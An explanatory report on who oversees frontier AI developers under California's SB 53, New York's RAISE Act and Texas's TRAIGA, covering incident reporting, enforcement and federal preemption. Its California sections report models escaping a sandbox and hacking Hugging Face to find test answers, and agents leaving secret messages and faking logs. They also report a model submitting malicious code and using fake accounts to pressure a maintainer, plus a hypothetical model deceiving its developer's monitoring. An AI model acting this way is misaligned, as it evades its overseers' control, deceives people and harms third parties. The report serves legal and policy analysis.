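# Who oversees frontier AI under California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Texas TRAIGA

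## The three laws, whom they cover and which offices they name

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Texas's TRAIGA each name public offices to oversee companies that develop artificial intelligence. In California, developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. Cal OES reviews the reports but cannot impose penalties; only the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can sue for them. In New York, from 1 January 2027, developers will report to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The largest developers must also register with DIGIT, which can write rules and fine companies that fail to register. The attorney general can sue over most other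 violations. In Texas, no office receives incident reports. The attorney general takes consumer complaints, investigates and sues, and the seven-member Texas AI Council makes non-binding recommendations.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) is the oldest of the three laws. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and both laws took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

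Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the act into line with SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's official contents page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), so in December 2026 its duties are still a few weeks away.

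### Frontier models and the companies that develop them

The main definitions in SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), match almost word for word those in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. Both laws define a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, has general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through further training.

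A **frontier developer** is a company (or any other "person" in the legal sense) that has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it, so a small laboratory counts as large if its corporate group's combined revenue is above the threshold.

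Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a frontier developer's duties depend on its size. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company. In both laws, the penalty clauses for unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but neither state's attorney general could recover that civil penalty from it.

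In these laws, a **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three listed ways: the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

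The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, so a stock market crash alone cannot meet the billion-dollar threshold.

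A **critical safety incident** is the event that a frontier developer must report. The two laws list the same four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
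- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside any test meant to provoke such deception, and thereby shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Deception is the only item on the list that requires no actual harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable under these definitions if it leads to no injury or catastrophe. SB 53 uses a wider definition for its whistleblower protections. That definition also covers weight theft that results in property damage, and it extends to foundation models below the frontier threshold.

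Under the deception clause, a model deceiving its developer during a test designed to provoke deception does not count as an incident. Outside such a test, deception counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Neither statute sets a numerical threshold or a procedure for deciding this. The developer judges first because it holds the evidence and files the report.

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, and it also exempts the Empire AI research consortium. SB 53 has no comparable territorial clause and no university exemption.

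### What Texas covers instead

TRAIGA covers AI systems generally, not just frontier models. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the law's enrolled text, defines an artificial intelligence system as any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, decisions or other outputs capable of affecting a physical or virtual environment. This definition includes spam filters as well as chatbots. The law applies to anyone who does business in Texas, produces a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state, and it sets no threshold of computing power or revenue.

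TRAIGA mainly forbids building or using AI for certain purposes. Nobody may develop or deploy a system in a manner that intentionally aims to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact, meaning an uneven effect on different groups, is not enough on its own to prove intent to discriminate. Some bans apply only if the maker's *sole* intent was to impair someone's constitutional rights, or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. The law separately bars intentionally developing or distributing systems that hold sexual text conversations while imitating a child. Government bodies face extra restrictions on social scoring and biometric identification. They must also tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers owe their patients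 a similar notice.

TRAIGA's rules do not depend on how powerful a model is or how much damage it could do. The law does not mention catastrophic risk or require companies to publish a safety framework or report incidents. A developer would not violate TRAIGA just by losing control of a model, because the bans that apply to private companies depend largely on what the people behind the system intended.

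Texas therefore has no office with a specific duty to watch frontier developers. The attorney general has exclusive authority to enforce the bans, except that licensing agencies may add sanctions against their own licensees after a court has found a violation. The Texas AI Council may study AI and advise the legislature, but the statute bars it from issuing binding rules. Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) names California's and New York's laws as its models and describes Illinois as the third state with comprehensive frontier AI legislation, a count that excludes Texas.

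### Federal efforts to displace the state laws

All three laws face a threat of federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no such statute for AI, and most of the pressure for preemption had come from the executive branch.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws became ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband grant program. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade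 Commission voted 2–0 to invite public comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, federal regulation would displace a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

The legal force of these measures is in dispute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC has told the commission that it cannot preempt them either. The objection is serious because an executive order is not a statute and a task force can only ask courts to strike a law down. But even without a court ruling, the funding condition and a lawsuit each give a state a reason to soften its law.

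Colorado may be an example, though its motives are hard to separate. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. xAI has also challenged a California statute, separate from SB 53, that requires companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block that statute, and California has asked the federal appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The outcome could matter for SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information about their models. Neither dispute is over SB 53, the RAISE Act or TRAIGA, and Broadband Breakfast's review of the federal campaign, from 29 November 2026, names no suit against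 any of them.

Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive branch probably cannot do. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

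Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is more specific and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly concern risk transparency and incident reporting. TRAIGA is much less exposed because it mainly bans AI intended for certain uses, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors and rules for those who deploy or use AI.

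On 19 November, however, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. That would considerably change what California and New York stand to lose, but somebody would have to decide which laws are "more protective", and the answer might differ by provision. For instance, New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, so a federal deadline between the two could displace California's rule and leave New York's in place. The bill's prospects now depend on the next Congress. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

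The states have prepared for federal preemption in different ways. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The RAISE Act has no such clause, but the rest of it survives if a court strikes down a part. Under these two laws, Cal OES and DIGIT may each designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A company that follows the designated standard then satisfies the state's reporting rule, though New York would still require a copy of each report. When Governor Abbott signed TRAIGA, he wrote in a statement attached to the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) that if federal law ultimately prohibits state enforcement of AI rules, he will instruct executive agencies to protect the state's federal funding.

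### An invented incident

Suppose all three laws are in force as they now stand. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a large frontier developer determines that one of its frontier models has deceived the company's monitoring. The deception happened during ordinary work, outside any test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the company's own staff use the model, and nobody is hurt. The company does business in all three states and runs the model partly in New York, which brings the model within the RAISE Act.

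In California and New York, the company has a critical safety incident even though no one was injured. The model is unreleased, but the company must still report the incident, because the duty to report does not depend on deployment, which both laws define as making a model available to a third party. Each state's reporting form must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The exact hour matters most in New York, where the 72 hours run from when the company determined that an incident had occurred, or from when it learned enough to reasonably believe one had, which could be earlier than 9:00. TRAIGA contains no reporting duty.

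## Reporting an incident in California: the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added the reporting procedure to California's Business and Professions Code, from section 22757.10 onward.

### Filing a report

Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, but only frontier developers are required to. Both use a secure online portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks.

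The form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that the required information is too thin, because a date and a brief summary would not show officials how hard a model's test environment was to escape or how long the company took to notice.

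The report is due within 15 days of the developer "discovering" the incident, a word the statute does not define. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious physical injury, the developer also has to disclose it within 24 hours. This urgent notice goes to whichever authority suits the nature of the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which may or may not be Cal OES. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) refers to "appropriate authorities", which matches the statute, but the law firm Fisher Phillips appears to say the notice goes to Cal OES. The statute has no provision for the urgent notice to replace the 15-day report, so a cautious company would submit both.

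Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. The law sets no minimum standard for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting rules of this kind reward companies for assessing less. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat, because large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess risk from internal use, and must follow it.

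### Who can see the reports

Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employees' whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request government documents. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments, but late amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis.

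Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The sharing clause does not mention internal-use risk summaries, and a separate clause limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know. This is odd because the summaries may hold the earliest evidence of danger from unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena object to such limits in state laws because the federal government is the most likely to act on threats to national security.

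The public will see only anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send this information to the Legislature and the governor in a yearly report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, gives that day as the first due date.

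### What Cal OES can do, and what only the attorney general can

Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. If it accepts a federal reporting standard as equivalent, a developer can declare to Cal OES that it will follow that standard instead. From then on, the developer violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal standard.

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company, demand documents, order a model shut down or impose a fine. If a report is vague, Cal OES can ask for more detail, but the act does not oblige the company to answer.

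The attorney general may sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own frontier AI framework. A court can then impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the bill's passage. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers.

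The attorney general also receives whistleblower reports. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

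Cal OES is not on that list. An employee who used its public portal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves in place. Section 1102.5 also matters for staff outside the safety teams. Late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

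A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Starting in 2027, the attorney general and Cal OES must each send the Legislature and governor an anonymized annual report.

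By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the Legislature can change the thresholds.

### Leaders, staff and money

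Caroline Thomas Jacobs directs Cal OES and is the state's homeland security adviser, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026). She took over during 2026; Christina Curry was acting director in March. The attorney general is Rob Bonta.

Xavier Becerra won the November 2026 election for governor and succeeds Newsom in January 2027. The governor appoints the director of Cal OES, so Becerra can keep or replace Thomas Jacobs. Voters elect the attorney general separately, and did so on the same ballot. Whoever holds that office from January will decide whether to bring cases under SB 53.

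Newsom's proposed budget for the fiscal year starting in July 2026 would give Cal OES two positions and $618,000 to run the SB 53 reporting channels. The Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, would get eight positions and $2.2 million to implement the law. These figures come from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March. Committee staff recommended holding the items open, so the final amounts may differ. Cal OES as a whole would have 1,914 positions and about $3 billion under the same proposal, with most of the money going to grants and disaster funding.

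Cal OES has hired at least one person with a background in AI policy. Michael Chen co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, while at the University of Oxford, and has since moved to the office. In August Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program inside the Cybersecurity Integration Center, but the program is meant to protect public systems and infrastructure from attack, not to supervise AI developers.

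In late 2025, Bonta also planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver et al., of the law firm Jenner & Block, 2025). By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The program covers much more than SB 53; at the time, his office was investigating xAI over sexualized images generated by its chatbot Grok.

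### The law's first year

No company had publicly confirmed filing a critical safety incident report by early December 2026, but the reports are confidential, so Cal OES may have received some. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

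In the best-known allegation of a violation, the watchdog group The Midas Project claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute is over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which explains how the company handles severe risks. OpenAI disputes the allegation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model's safety report was meant to clarify it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*. The disagreement exposes a weakness in SB 53, because a company writes the framework it can be penalized for breaking, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

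No penalty suit under SB 53 had become public by early December, but Bonta has opened an investigation into OpenAI over a cyberattack that its models carried out in July. According to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) in Shopifreaks, a trade newsletter relaying Politico's reporting, OpenAI also made binding security commitments to Bonta's office in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. He can therefore pursue the company without relying on SB 53.

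### The invented incident in California

If a company discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has used deception to evade the company's monitoring, its report to Cal OES is due by Tuesday 16 March. The duty to report within 24 hours applies only if the deception also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If the company files nothing, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The statute has no daily fine, so the maximum is the same whether the company files on 17 March or never files, though a court should treat the short delay as less severe. A misleading public statement about the incident could be a separate violation, with another penalty of up to $1 million.

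Cal OES must review the report but cannot send inspectors. It may forward the report to the governor or a federal agency. The public would probably first see the incident as part of an anonymized total in the yearly report due on 1 January 2028.

### Real incidents tested against the definition

The July cyberattack is the best guide to how California interprets the definition, because Cal OES has given its view of the case. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director for homeland security, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

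The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody was hurt. The law lists an autonomous cyberattack as one route to catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. That leaves the clause on deceiving the developer. It excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.

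Evidence of deception has also grown since Snow testified. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The case for reporting now depends mainly on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. Cal OES's answer in August was reasonable given the evidence public at the time, but it should not settle the question.

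OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another containment failure, in September. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Unauthorized internet access is not itself a critical safety incident, so if nobody was hurt, the event was reportable only if it met every condition of the deception clause. A model that simply used a connection someone had left open would not qualify. The 11-day pause suggests that OpenAI took the failure seriously, but that does not affect whether the event was reportable under the statute.

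Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 provides a clearer case. During a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and found that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month. But the model deceived an outside programmer, and SB 53 counts only deception "against the frontier developer" that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring. On these facts, Anthropic was not obliged to report anything.

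Some of the wording that excludes these cases came from the final amendments, which narrowed some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to the Legislature's analysis. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether an emergency agency is the right recipient

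Critics doubt that a disaster agency can judge the behavior of frontier models. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources and expertise to assess unreleased models, and that reports do little good if the agency receiving them has limited authority. The proposed staffing supports the concern, since two employees would run both reporting channels. The Legislature also passed SB 53 without an estimate of its cost to Cal OES, because late amendments gave the office its role after the fiscal analysis.

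There is still a practical case for Cal OES, which already has connections that a new AI regulator would have had to build from nothing. It houses the state's cybersecurity center, which shares threat intelligence with federal, local and private partners, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing. State law, as recorded in the legal database Counsel Stack, makes the center's response team California's lead unit for detecting and responding to cyber threats. Another statute directs Cal OES to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties.

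These strengths matter most in an emergency, when the state must warn hospitals or protect a power grid. But SB 53 does not guarantee that Cal OES will receive the 24-hour notice of such an emergency. It guarantees the office only the 15-day report, which may describe a deception that has hurt nobody and that only a specialist can interpret. The background paper, written for legislators, describes reportable incidents only as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception. Cal OES is a sensible place to send reports, but it needs AI specialists to read them and the power to demand further evidence.

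### Proposals to extend the law

OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not the September incident if the model only reached the internet.

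On 18 September, Newsom ordered Cal OES and the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes, including a way to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Depending on how legislators define loss of control, such a requirement could cover both OpenAI events without proof of deception or injury.

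The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for wider incident reporting, state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

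On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could prepare to carry them out. The order cannot widen SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. That requires legislation, which could take effect immediately if passed in a special session. With a new Legislature due to be sworn in on 7 December, Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call a special session, according to Wolffe (2026) in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*. Becerra has said he wants "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" in the law.

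## Registering and reporting in New York: the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general

The RAISE Act did not originally involve the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The text that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. California similarly relies on a disaster agency. But Hochul had already agreed with legislators to change New York's arrangement, and she promised in her signing memo that a new office would receive the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

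The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the first version of the RAISE Act and replaced it with a new Article 44-B. The article's first section, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), gives the work to an unnamed office inside DFS that reports to the department's head, the superintendent. The name DIGIT comes from Hochul's plans of early 2026. She also wanted the office to oversee the state's other digital technology laws, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

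The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The old figure still appears online, for example in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), which reproduces the repealed penalties as section 1422. That section now contains the reporting rules.

### Registering with DIGIT

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs. The rule is in section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Smaller frontier developers do not have to file. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models do not have to file either, because they are not frontier developers.

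The statement mostly identifies the company's owners and contacts. It lists the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three contact people. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did at any time in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer the threshold is 50 percent, so many would have nobody to list. DIGIT decides what else the statement must contain, but the act itself does not require a company to describe its models or show that they are safe.

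A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. No names were public in mid-November, when a small news blog found the portal behind a login (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). The list will be short because, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the law in practice reaches a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

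### Paying for the office

DFS divides the cost of administering the act, including overheads, among the large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". The act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered. Equal shares would be $1 million each, but if DFS set the shares in proportion to revenue, the largest company might pay most of the total.

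DFS has proposed this kind of charge before. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reported that the department planned to bill cryptocurrency companies according to its total spending on overseeing them. A crypto company that failed to pay within 30 days could lose its license. The RAISE Act does not require AI developers to hold such a license, so a developer that does not pay would be billed for the amount owed and possibly fined.

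### Frameworks and internal-use summaries

A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists. They include:

- how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it secures unreleased model weights;
- how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

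The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years.

Companies must send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months. A company can ask for another schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it, whereas in California the company chooses its own. As in California, the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments.

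### Reporting an incident

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. Under section 1422 (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off a formal conclusion.

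The contents of the form, the option to amend a report later and the 24-hour notice of imminent danger are the same as in California. The public will also be able to report incidents to DIGIT once the law is in force, though the office does not have to review these reports.

The RAISE Act protects employees less than SB 53 does, because the amended article has no whistleblower section. A 2025 draft, S. 6953-A, on the New York State Senate website, would have barred retaliation against staff and contractors who took serious concerns to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee. Whistleblowers must now rely on other laws, which the act leaves intact. The attorney general's office did publicize a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

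### Who can see the reports

The act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption for the summaries appears to contain a drafting error, since it refers to assessments under section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook the error, but someone seeking the documents could raise it.

Other officials in New York may see more than they would in California, because DIGIT can send other governmental entities both incident reports and internal-use summaries, while California's sharing clause omits the summaries. DIGIT must also consider sending them to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it does not have to send them, so the attorney general, who can sue, may never see a report that DIGIT has read. When a company fails to report, DIGIT may have nothing to pass on unless an employee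 or a member of the public has come forward.

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees, and DIGIT can use it to recommend changes to the act. The section doesn't require DIGIT to publish the report, though the office would have little reason to keep an anonymized report secret. California's first report is due a year earlier.

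### Fines, lawsuits and rules

DIGIT itself can impose fines only over registration and payment. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or leaves false information uncorrected. It can also impose a fine equal to any unpaid assessment. A company that went a year without filing would owe $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of annual revenue at the $500 million threshold.

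The attorney general enforces the safety duties. Section 1427, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), lets her sue a large frontier developer on the same grounds as in California, including failure to send a required document or report an incident. A court can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. A false or misleading statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

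The two offices' powers may overlap. A disclosure statement arguably counts as a document that the act requires a company to send. If so, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million from a company that never registered, on top of DIGIT's daily fine. The act allows both because the daily fine is in addition to other penalties.

DIGIT can also write rules, which may be its most important power. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including post-incident information and copies of companies' frameworks. Incident reports in both states can be very brief, but New York can ask for more without new legislation. Press coverage of the office in September and November mentioned no draft rules, and the section granting the power does not take effect until 1 January.

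Under the RAISE Act, neither office can order a company to shut down a model. The attorney general's section provides only for money penalties. The act bans operating without a disclosure statement, much as a licensing rule would, but it gives DIGIT no safety grounds for refusing or revoking a statement. The 2025 draft was much stronger, since it prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction.

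The attorney general may still be able to act under other laws. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the act does not limit existing remedies. One of these is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in a business. It is uncertain whether a court would halt a frontier model on that basis, particularly over a single missed report. Hochul said in September that the state could look into an AI "kill switch", but the act does not provide for one.

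### Leaders and staff

Kaitlin Asrow leads DFS as acting superintendent. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced the appointment of Marc Gilman as DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee. Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. The state had not publicly named a director by early December, and public accounts of the office do not give its headcount or budget. The assessments should eventually cover the office's costs, but the office has had to build the portal and start hiring before anyone has to pay them.

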